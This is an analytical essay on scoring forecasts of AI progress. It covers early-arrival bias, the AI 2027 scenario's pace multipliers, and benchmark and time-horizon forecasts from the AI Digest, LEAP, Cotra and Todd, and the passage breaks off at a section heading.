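Suppose a group's forecasts for 100 milestones are perfectly calibrated. Each forecast has a median at the start of 2030, and the milestones actually happen at an even rate from the start of 2024 to the start of 2036. A reviewer who checks at the end of 2026, three years into the 12, finds that 25 milestones have happened. All 25 were early, by 4.5 years on average, so the reviewer wrongly concludes that the group badly underestimates progress.

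The forecasts have no bias. The reviewer could only see early arrivals, because every late one is still to come.

The bias can also give the less accurate forecaster a better score. Suppose forecaster G correctly spreads the probability evenly over the 12 years, while forecaster H expects the milestone too early and spreads all the probability evenly over the first six.

| | Each of 25 settled | Each of 75 open | Total, settled only | Total, all 100 |
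|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | −2.48 | −0.29 | −62.1 | −83.7 |
| H | −1.79 | −0.69 | −44.8 | −96.8 |

On the settled milestones, H is ahead by 17 nats because it gave each of their dates twice the density that G did. But H also gave every milestone a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2026, and 75 didn't happen by then. When those open milestones are included, G leads by 13 nats. G also has the better average CRPS up to the end of 2026, at 0.31 years against 0.38 for H.

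The reviewer can also grade G by the number of settled milestones. G's curve implies about 25 by the review, give or take about four if the milestones are independent. If 40 had happened, the reviewer would have good evidence that G was too slow, regardless of how early any of them looked.

Questions about a fixed date, such as the best MATH score on June 30, 2022, avoid the problem because they can be settled on that date whether progress is fast or slow. A question that asks when X will happen can be settled early only if X happens.

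### The Olympiad gold medal

The tournament included both questions with fixed deadlines and questions that asked for a date. The institute averaged the probabilities that each group gave to the outcomes of four AI questions and got 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for domain experts. Three of the four had fixed deadlines. The fourth, the Olympiad question, asked for a date and could have settled in 2025 only if the medal came early, so including it pulls the averages down. A fair review would also score the date questions whose events haven't happened yet. When the institute published its review, it had outcomes for only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the next large group settles in 2030.

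The Olympiad miss is still large. If the percentages cover everything up to the end of 2025, the medal came at the 2nd percentile of the superforecasters' curve and the 9th of the experts'. With dates, a low percentile means progress was faster than forecast. That is 5.4 bits of surprise for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the experts. A forecaster with correct curves would average 1.4 bits.

The proper log score uses the probability assigned to 2025 itself. The Olympiad is held once a year, so there were three contests between the tournament and the end of 2025. If each group spread its percentage evenly over them, the superforecasters gave the 2025 contest 0.8% and the experts gave it 2.9%. The experts lead by 1.3 nats whether the score uses these probabilities or the totals for all three contests.

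How much that lead matters depends on the open questions. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches people in all areas, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If the answer is yes, the experts gain 2.2 nats on the superforecasters. If it is no, the superforecasters gain only 0.08, so they would need about 16 such questions to end in "no" to make up for what they lost on the Olympiad question alone. This difference is appropriate because the experts' 9% was a mild claim that a "no" would hardly contradict. But a reviewer who skips the open questions gives the superforecasters no credit for them.

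### Famous open problems in mathematics

Forecasts of when AI would solve famous open problems were wrong by much more. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution that its AI had found to one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

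The researchers expected a wait of between 29 and 30 years, but OpenAI's solution came after 21 months. They overestimated the wait by about 28 years, or a factor of 17.

The median alone doesn't show how surprised respondents should be. If a typical respondent thought the chance of a solution was the same every year, a median of 29.5 years means 2.3% a year, and a 4% chance of a solution within 21 months. If the respondent instead had a bell curve on the natural logarithm of the wait, with the same median and a standard deviation of 1, the chance was about 0.2%. A solution that early would be bad luck under the first forecast but close to a refutation of the second.

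The wording of such a question also affects when it resolves. "Like a Millennium problem" could cover any famous problem of similar difficulty, or only the ones on the list. More results would count under the looser reading, so the first would probably come sooner. A question that requires the prize to be awarded would resolve only after the formal validation.

A related question with a deadline went to LEAP, a monthly panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 30% or less, and a quarter said 81% or more.

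Graded as yes-or-no forecasts, these look respectable.

| Expert | Chance by 2040 | Brier score | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter, at most | 30% | 0.49 | 2.4% |
| Median | 60% | 0.16 | 5.9% |
| Top quarter, at least | 81% | 0.04 | 10.5% |

The last column assumes the same chance of a solution in each of the 15 years. The solution came about a year after the panel answered, so the median expert had given roughly 6% to a solution that soon. An expert who gave 81% by the deadline, which earns a nearly perfect Brier score, had given about 10%. Grading against a distant deadline misses the surprise of an early arrival, just as grading against a threshold of 40 missed the surprise of a score of 80. Experts may have expected the chance to rise or fall over the years, which is a good reason for panels to ask about several dates.

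Todd himself gave a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off". That estimate has a Brier score of 0.86 and a log score of −2.7. The solution also came 15 months before his deadline. If he had spread the 7% evenly from August 2025, when he joined LEAP, to the deadline, only about half of it, or 3.5%, would have fallen before the solution.

He says he missed because he hadn't expected systems to reach the top of FrontierMath so quickly, and because he had thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The second reason probably explains more, because it is an assumption about the nature of mathematical research. Someone who holds it will forecast dates that are too late for every open problem, so the hundreds of solved problems count as far fewer than hundreds of separate misses.

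A few people did expect it. Todd mentions Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

### AI 2027 and its pace multipliers

The best-documented forecast that predicted faster AI progress than occurred is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about how AI might develop from mid-2025 on at a fictional leading company called OpenBrain. In 2027 the company's AI takes over coding and then research, and superintelligence follows within the year. The story includes figures for benchmark scores, company revenue and computing power, so people can check it against events as they happen.

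In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated a pace multiplier for each of 15 quantitative predictions, using data up to the end of 2025. It concluded that progress had gone at about 65% of the forecast pace.

One of the simplest cases is the value of OpenAI. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out on April 3, 2025, and the scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion in June. OpenAI got there in October. Counting to the middle of each month,

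pace = expected wait / actual wait = 2.4 months / 6.4 months = 0.38.

Lifland gave the project's own figure as 0.44 in the comments on an article in the newsletter Second Thoughts. Moving the June date to the end of the month would explain the gap, which shows how rough a multiplier is when the expected wait is so short. He thought valuations were about on trend again by the time he wrote.

For a benchmark, the multiplier can compare gains in score instead of waiting times. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix real faults in software. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The actual gain was 2.5 points instead of 13, which gives a multiplier of 0.19, or 0.16 if the gains are measured in log-odds. Revenue was higher than in the scenario, with OpenAI earning about $20 billion a year when the scenario had $18 billion.

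The multipliers can also be used to forecast dates. The scenario's takeoff, the run from automated coding to superintelligence, fills the year 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after adjusting for this, they estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

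### How the 65% depends on the arithmetic

The 65% is an average over categories of prediction, such as computing power or revenue and valuation, and averages of this kind ranged from 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The difference comes from computing power, which accounts for 7 of the 15 predictions and was mostly on pace. If all seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged 53%.

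The team preferred the categories because its main uncertainty was what a given amount of computing power would make possible, and predictions about computing power don't test that. This is a good argument, but the choice changes the forecast a lot. With a multiplier of 0.84, the takeoff would run from about May 2027 to July 2028, starting seven months earlier and ending a year earlier.

An error in a published graph made an even bigger difference to one grade. The scenario's curve for METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate rose too fast because the team had drawn it with a shortcut instead of taking a typical path from its simulation. The actual time horizon was progressing at 1.04 times the forecast pace when measured against a central path from the simulation, but at 0.66 times when measured against the published curve.

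The right number for grading the team's record is 0.66, because readers relied on the published curve, and forecasters could always improve their grades if they were allowed to correct their curves after seeing the data. To check whether the simulation describes the world, 1.04 is the better number.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* explains that fixing faults in the simulation itself moved its median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. If none arrives by then, the original version will score −0.80 and the corrected one −0.36.

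The strangest grade was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Its pace was 0.17. Kokotajlo explained that the project had overestimated uplift at the start of the scenario, before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down, so the whole line had shifted downwards while its slope stayed about the same. In an invented example, uplift was forecast to rise from 1.30 to 1.60, and the best estimates are now 1.10 at the start and 1.35 at the end. Measured from the old starting point, uplift has risen by 0.05 of the forecast 0.30, a pace of 0.17. Measured from the new one, it has risen by 0.25, a pace of 0.83. The project did make a mistake about the level of uplift in April 2025, but a pace multiplier makes that mistake look like slow progress.

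By the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at roughly 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. Some of the rise reflected faster progress, especially in revenue. The scenario put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic's was about $65 billion, according to Todd. But the project had also changed the set of predictions, dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, where progress had been slow, and the computing predictions for late 2025. A grader would need the same set on both dates to know how much of the rise from 65% to 75% came from faster progress.

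### Grading the most likely year as if it were the middle one

*AI 2027* describes a faster pace than its writers expected on balance, so a pace of 0.65 doesn't show that their own forecast was a third too fast. They chose 2027 because it was their mode, the single most likely year, and according to a note on the scenario's website, their medians were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that the median had moved later by the time they published.

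For dates, the mode usually comes before the median, because the curve has a long tail to the right. If the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of *σ*, then

mode = median × *e*^(−*σ*²).

With a *σ* of 0.6, the most likely wait (the mode) is 70% of the median wait. Even if a forecaster's curve is exactly right, they should expect milestones to arrive later than the mode 73% of the time, and a typical pace multiplier measured against the mode is 0.7.

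AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that in April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Taking the middle of each year, progress would have had to run at 0.69 of the AI 2027 scenario's pace to meet Kokotajlo's median and at 0.36 to meet Lifland's. The February grade of 0.65 was therefore about what Kokotajlo expected and much faster than Lifland expected. The comparison is rough, since either of them could have expected normal progress until 2026 and a delay afterwards, but it makes "35% too slow" a poor summary of how wrong they were.

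Newspapers made the same mix-up in reverse. The project complains that the Guardian, the Independent and others compared the old mode of 2027 with newer medians and reported a large shift to later dates. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 to December 2030. His forecasts then moved earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected, and by August it was November 2027.

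When a forecast has been revised so many times, the grade depends on which version the grader picks. If the Automated Coder arrives in November 2027, Kokotajlo's January 2026 median will have been about two years too late and his August median exactly right. Grading only the last forecast would favour people who keep revising until the event is obvious, so it is fairer to weight each forecast by how long it stood.

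Detailed scenarios are also hard to grade. Lifland says in the interview that vague statements are more likely to come true, and that spelling out specifics is valuable even when any one of them is unlikely. A story with dozens of specifics will almost certainly get some wrong, so the misses in *AI 2027* are weak evidence that its writers forecast badly. Grading the writers fairly requires the distributions they published alongside the scenario.

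The team's newer forecasts, from August 2026, missed in the other direction. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Measured from April 2025, the scenario took 24 months to reach that point and reality took 19, so reality moved 1.26 times as fast.

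Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's model-based forecast, the team's most aggressive, had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at under 4%. That is over 4.6 bits of surprise, comparable to the superforecasters' miss on the Olympiad. The size of this miss is uncertain because METR's range for the overall rate is wide. Counting 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7, for the central estimate, but 1.2 for the low end of METR's range and 2.4 for the high end.

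## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 checked against results

Questions with a fixed deadline avoid the bias towards early arrivals, and several groups have answered such questions for the end of 2025 and the end of 2026. The 2025 questions have resolved, while the 2026 questions stay open until December 31. Record scores can't fall, so the current records are already minimums for some of the 2026 results.

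### The AI Digest survey

The AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, whom it found mostly through X and its newsletter. They were fairly junior, according to Epoch AI. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

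Five of the questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench is METR's set of seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches human experts. Cybench takes its tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer chores such as adding page numbers to a document. The other two questions below were about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

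| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result | Miss in points | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | n/a | n/a |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −0.55 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20.0 | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +0.03 |
| Public concern | 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | −1.4 | −1.18 |
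| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | n/a | n/a |

The forecasters were very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, and too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern. The miss on public concern is the second smallest in points but the largest in log-odds, because the forecast was more than three times the result.

Revenue was 1.9 times the forecast, partly because forecasters were given an old starting figure. The $4.7 billion total they saw used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. If the median forecaster simply multiplied the $4.7 billion, they expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. It grew about 4.8-fold from the correct starting point. The old figure therefore accounts for a factor of 1.36 and faster growth for a factor of 1.40, each about half of the miss on a logarithmic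 scale.

The SWE-bench miss is harder to measure because some of the benchmark's tasks are faulty. Epoch AI cites analyses that put the error rate between 5% and 10%. If no system can solve the faulty tasks, the miss grows from −0.55 to −0.78 at a 5% error rate and to −1.60 at 10%. In Epoch AI's runs, all the models together had solved 87% of the tasks at least once, so for the median forecast of 88% to be right, a single system had to do about as well as all of them combined.

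A late correction can change a forecast's grade. For OSWorld, Epoch AI first recorded a result of 66.3%, a miss of 6.3 points, and later raised it to 72.6%, which doubled the miss. The benchmark's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so by December the test was no longer in the form the forecasters had predicted scores for.

On Cybench, many forecasters thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, since a system good at hacking contests would attract scrutiny. They were partly forecasting what companies would publish, so their misses are weaker evidence of how they viewed AI capabilities. Epoch AI also noticed that some forecasters gave low numbers because the benchmark felt hard, without trying to extend the existing trend.

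The pooled median forecast on FrontierMath landed within a point of the result because two groups' errors offset each other, so it is less impressive than it looks. According to Epoch AI, the median before OpenAI released o3 was about 30% below the final result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people who answered before the release and 275 after. The starting figure of 24% was off here too. It came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while Epoch AI's highest measurement of the same model was about 18.7%.

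### What a median of medians leaves out

The survey's headline forecast is the median of respondents' medians, a single number with no distribution around it. The OSWorld result was 12.6 points higher, which could be the 60th percentile of a wide forecast or the 99th of a narrow one. Without a distribution, nobody can calculate a log score or say whether the forecasters should have been surprised.

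The AI Digest did let people add an 80% interval to each answer, and between 35% and 39% of respondents gave a valid one.

| Question | Share of 80% intervals that held the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 57.7% |

On average, 81% of the forecasters' 80% intervals contained the result for the five benchmarks, and 77% did for all seven questions, very near the 80% expected of well-calibrated forecasters. This is a much better record than the Hypermind contestants had on MATH and MMLU. But the people who gave intervals may have been more careful than the rest, and the 111 intervals on revenue amount to far fewer than 111 independent tests, because a single surprise in revenue affects them all. Seven outcomes show little more than that the intervals were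 not wildly too narrow. The OSWorld figure may also predate the correction to the result.

The AI Digest ranked participants on a public leaderboard with scores from about −6 to 2. A lopsided range like this is expected from a rule that penalizes large misses heavily, as the log score does. Lifland kept his own entry anonymous because he chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved. Cotra came third and Kokotajlo 41st out of 413. Kokotajlo's worst question relative to other forecasters was RE-Bench, where he expected faster progress than occurred.

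People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as well as people who expected it later. Their mean scores were −0.014 and +0.059, respectively, a difference that chance could easily produce. Someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think benchmarks are a poor guide to when AI will replace workers, so a good one-year record on benchmark questions is weak evidence for either group's long-range dates.

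### Four forecasts of one FrontierMath score

Other groups forecast the same end-of-2025 FrontierMath score and published percentiles. One was a small crowd on Metaculus, which answered *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). Two others were LEAP's experts and its members of the public, who first answered in the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the median panelist's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.

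The outcome percentiles in the table below come from a bell curve for Metaculus and the public, and from straight-line interpolation between the published percentiles for the experts. The last column is the average pinball loss over the three percentiles, in benchmark points. LEAP uses the same rule to score its panelists.

| Forecasters | 25th | Median | 75th | Percentile of 40.7% | Pinball loss |
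|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | n/a | 40% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Metaculus, 15 people | 52.0% | 65.7% | 78.5% | about 10th | 10.1 |
| LEAP experts | 23.3% | 31% | 41.3% | about 74th | 3.1 |
| LEAP public | 20% | 27% | 35% | about 88th | 5.4 |

The Metaculus crowd was 25 points too high, and the LEAP public was 14 points too low. None of these results is shocking. LEAP's panelists may have been low partly because their background material gave the record as 19%, the best score Epoch AI had measured itself, instead of OpenAI's 24%. Epoch AI's reviewer guessed too high. He expected a score clearly above 50% and later thought he had read too much into o3. The Metaculus crowd may have made the same mistake, but its question was open from December 2024 to the end of 2025, and some forecasters may have answered before o3 came out.

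The LEAP researchers raised any forecast below 19% to 19%, since the record couldn't go down. This avoided one of the problems with the Hypermind contest.

### LEAP's forecasts for 2026 and later

The experts' forecast for the end of 2027 has fared much worse than the one for 2025. The median expert's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 38%, 55% and 70%. Todd reports that the best FrontierMath score had reached 94% by September 2026, 24 points above the 75th percentile with 15 months to go. That score also exceeded the median expert's 75th percentile for the end of 2030, which was 93%.

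LEAP didn't ask about the distribution above the 75th percentile, so the percentile at which 94% falls depends on the curve assumed there. A bell curve in percentage points puts 94% at the 95th percentile, and a bell curve in log-odds puts it at the 99.5th. Murphy and colleagues fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0% and 100%, which puts it at about the 99th. They warn that these fits may be less reliable in the tails.

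The median expert's curve is also narrower than the panel's combined curve. Murphy and colleagues found that, on average, individual uncertainty made up 49% of the total variation in forecasts, and disagreement between people the other 51%. A curve that included both would be about 1.4 times as wide. On the log-odds scale, this would move the result from the 99.5th percentile to about the 96th, so a 1-in-200 surprise for the typical expert was closer to a 1-in-28 surprise for the whole panel.

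Several panelists who gave low forecasts wrote that the fastest progress was over and that scores were approaching the flat part of an S-shaped curve. Others doubted that language models could ever do creative mathematics. One panelist with a higher forecast noted that scores on MATH had risen from 7% in 2021 to 90% in 2024, and concluded that 70% to 80% or more was plausible on FrontierMath by 2028. MATH was the right kind of precedent, but the forecast date was still too late.

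Todd gives his own LEAP forecast as 32% by the end of 2026. Measured against 94%, that would be off by 62 points, or 3.5 in log-odds, a larger miss than Hypermind's on MATH. But LEAP's FrontierMath question had deadlines at the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, not 2026, and 32% is almost exactly the median expert's forecast for 2025. If Todd's forecast was actually for 2025, it missed by 8.7 points, or 0.38 in log-odds.

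#### LiveCodeBench Pro

LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. In a LEAP survey open from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which the Forecasting Research Institute treats as a minimum for the final result. Todd says the record had reached 53% by the end of 2025, while his own forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%.

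The set had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment under the institute's summary, so each is worth 6.7 percentage points. The median expert's 14% is about two problems, GPT-5.2's 33% is five, and 53% is eight. A system with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and a lucky five is more likely still because the record is the best of many systems' attempts. Such a system would solve eight or more about once in 3,000 tries. The 33% score alone is therefore weak evidence that the experts were far off, but the 53% score is strong evidence.

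The commenter added that earlier systems had together solved three of the problems, though none had solved more than one. A forecaster who knew this could have guessed that a modest improvement would make the record jump. The question stays open until the end of the year, and the result can only rise before then. The institute's summary gives medians for 2026 but no percentiles, so the result's place in the experts' distribution is unknown.

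#### The 80% time horizon

From April 20 to May 11, 2026, LEAP asked respondents to forecast the longest METR time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That result exceeded the public's median, and the experts' median was only about 10% higher, with more than seven months left in the year.

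METR added newer models to its chart on November 20. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, describes the update but doesn't give an 80% horizon for those models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, provides indirect evidence by comparing estimates of METR's 80% horizon, extrapolated from an index of benchmark scores, with data on real work inside AI companies. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 and 9 minutes. Multiplying them by Naam's ratios gives benchmark horizons of roughly 9 and 6 hours, about two to three times the panel's medians. Todd had predicted 6 hours, with a range of 5 to 9.

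Naam argues that the benchmark overstates what AI does in practice, and by his figures the gap is enormous. That is a good reason not to treat a 9-hour horizon as a measure of ordinary office work. It doesn't excuse the LEAP medians, because the panelists were asked to forecast METR's number. A forecaster who believed that real work would lag behind the benchmark should still have given a high forecast for the benchmark.

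The panel's longer forecasts look too late for the same reason. The median expert expected a system to reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028, and the public in 2037. Getting from 3.1 hours to 8 takes 1.4 doublings. The experts' answers for the end of 2026 and for 2030 implied about 1.2 doublings between those dates, after a doubling that had taken 18 days to show up in METR's data. If Naam's estimates are right, systems may already be at or near 8 hours.

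### Cotra's forecast, worked in full

In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast METR's 50% time horizon for the end of the year. She later gave her median as 24 hours, her 20th percentile as around 15 and her 80th as around 40. The record at the time was about 5 hours.

These percentiles are close to symmetric on a logarithmic scale. The natural logarithms of 15, 24 and 40 are 2.71, 3.18 and 3.69, so the 20th percentile is 0.47 below the median and the 80th is 0.51 above it. A bell curve has its 20th and 80th percentiles 0.84 standard deviations from the middle. Dividing the whole distance by twice that gives

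*σ* = (3.69 − 2.71) / 1.68 = 0.58.

The fitted curve has a median of 24 hours and 20th and 80th percentiles of 14.7 and 39.2 hours, which is close enough to what she wrote.

Finding the result to grade is harder. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February, at the 12th percentile of Cotra's year-end curve. In May, METR found that Mythos Preview was at the edge of what its tasks could measure. According to The Decoder, METR gave no precise figure above 16 hours because only five of its 228 tasks took that long or longer. METR (2026) then tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on what the model could do, though the results were consistent with roughly on-trend progress. Kinniment and colleagues' November update includes much longer tasks. According to Faisal's account of the update, recent models, including OpenAI's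 GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons keep doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Taking a work week as 40 hours, the provisional result is at Cotra's own 80th percentile. On the fitted curve it is 0.88 standard deviations above the middle, and

log score = −ln 0.58 − 0.92 − 0.88²/2 = −0.76 nats

when the unit is the logarithm of hours, or −4.45 when it is hours. Someone whose curve was right should expect −0.88 in the first unit, so the outcome was slightly less surprising than average. If a grader accepts only the old tasks, all that is known is that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Cotra's curve gave that a 76% chance, for a score of −0.28.

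### Revising in March

By March 5, Cotra had given up on this forecast, as she explained in a post about underestimating AI capabilities. With ten months left in the year, she no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. Her new guess was a time horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could be measured.

If Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon, her January median was clearly too low. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and ten more months at that rate would raise a 12-hour horizon to about 35 hours. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 82 hours. She also had evidence from outside METR's chart, such as agents that had written a browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

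The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was uncertain. Extending the long-run trend from Opus 4.5 gives about 6.3 hours for a model released when Opus 4.6 was. The measured value was 1.9 times that, a gap of only about one standard deviation of METR's measurement error. In METR's March note on modelling choices, a staff member describes fixing a mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons. The fix lowered some of them by up to 20%. A single measurement this noisy should change a year-end forecast less than a precise one. Opus 4.6's success on most of METR's longest tasks was probably the better reason to revise the forecast.

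Cotra gave no percentiles for her new guess, so the table is based on the assumption that its median is 100 hours and its width is the same as in January. Scores are in nats, with hours measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Horizon at the end of 2026 | Percentile in January's forecast | Log score, January | Log score, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 24th | −0.6 | −5.3 |
| 40 hours | 81st | −0.8 | −1.6 |
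| 100 hours | 99th | −3.4 | −0.4 |
| 200 hours | above 99.9th | −7.0 | −1.1 |

The two forecasts tie at 49 hours, the point halfway between 24 and 100 on a logarithmic scale. At 40 hours, the forecast she abandoned is still ahead by 0.85 nats, or by 0.39 if measurement error is as large as it was for Opus 4.6. A further 25% rise, to 50 hours, would put the March forecast ahead. The question is open until December 31. METR's new tasks add uncertainty because their human completion times are mostly estimates.

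Cotra took a risk by revising early that she could have avoided by keeping quiet. The January forecast stood for 50 days and the March one will have stood for 301, so a grader who weights forecasts by how long they stood will give March six times the weight. That seems right, because readers who wanted her view between March and December would have used the later number. Rewarding forecasters for keeping a forecast they no longer believe would be worse than occasionally penalizing a revision that went too far.

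### Her ten milestone forecasts

The January post also included ten yes-or-no forecasts, two in each of five areas. For each area, Cotra chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026 and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. She reviewed the forecasts as of August 13 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from AI models that sometimes disagreed about whether a task had been done.

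Two of the easier tasks were clearly done. AI systems had finished Pokémon games, and several had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. AI could probably make a simple visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt and was close to making a coherent four-minute video, but it was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Of the harder tasks, she judged that writing a paper for a top mathematics or computer science journal had been achieved in spirit, although readers doubted that AI could explain its results well enough. No AI had planned a wedding.

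Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of tasks completed by August 13 doesn't show this by itself. That date was 60% of the way from her forecast to the December deadline. If each task was equally likely to be completed at any time, an 80% chance by December means a 62% chance by mid-August, and a 20% chance means about 13%. She should have expected 3.7 of the ten tasks to be done by then, and a generous count is four. The evidence for faster progress comes from mathematics generally and from how far some results went past the bar. On the Olympiad, for example, more than one system got a perfect score.

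She gives a good reason not to raise her odds of the largest milestones in proportion. She had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

### Too narrow, or in the wrong place?

A forecast can miss because its distribution was too narrow or because its median was wrong. One way to tell which is to keep the median and calculate how wide the distribution would have needed to be. For the LEAP experts' FrontierMath forecast for 2027, the distribution would have to be nearly four times as wide on the log-odds scale to put 94% at the 75th percentile. Its 25th percentile would then be about 9%, far below the 19% that systems had already scored. No sensible width would have made up for that median, so the median was the main problem.

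Revenue in 2025 was nearly double the median forecast and fell outside 42% of the 80% intervals. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median for the leading companies was $225 billion, and he thinks the result may be lower but still within his interval.

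Todd counts three of his forecasts as inside his intervals and two as outside, both because progress was faster than he predicted. If these were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would do that badly about a quarter of the time, so the count is weak evidence about his calibration. His explanation for the misses is more informative. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Progress stayed on the fast trend. Cotra did something similar in January 2026, when she forecast 24 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20, and a doubling every four months would have given about 46.

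A forecaster who is unsure which of two trends will hold can reasonably put the median between them, but a distribution with a single peak there gives the most probability to an outcome that neither trend predicts. A distribution with a peak at each trend would match the forecaster's beliefs. LEAP's three percentiles and the AI Digest's single interval can't distinguish these two shapes.

Todd's other mistake was to measure benchmark gains in points. He now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 20%, instead of one from 10% to 12%. Log-odds give a similar result, with 0.71 for the first rise, 0.81 for the second and 0.20 for the third. Comparing gains by ratio works only while scores are low. FrontierMath is now close to its ceiling, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% even on the hardest tier. The experts' forecasts for 2027 and 2030 will therefore be checked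 against a benchmark that can no longer measure how much further AI has progressed.

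## What goes wrong when only surprising outcomes are graded

People usually look back at a forecast because something surprising has happened. They reread old predictions when an Olympiad gold medal comes years early, but rarely when a benchmark ends the year about where everyone expected. This habit distorts the grades, even if the grader applies a proper scoring rule to every forecast that is reviewed.

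### The forecaster's dilemma

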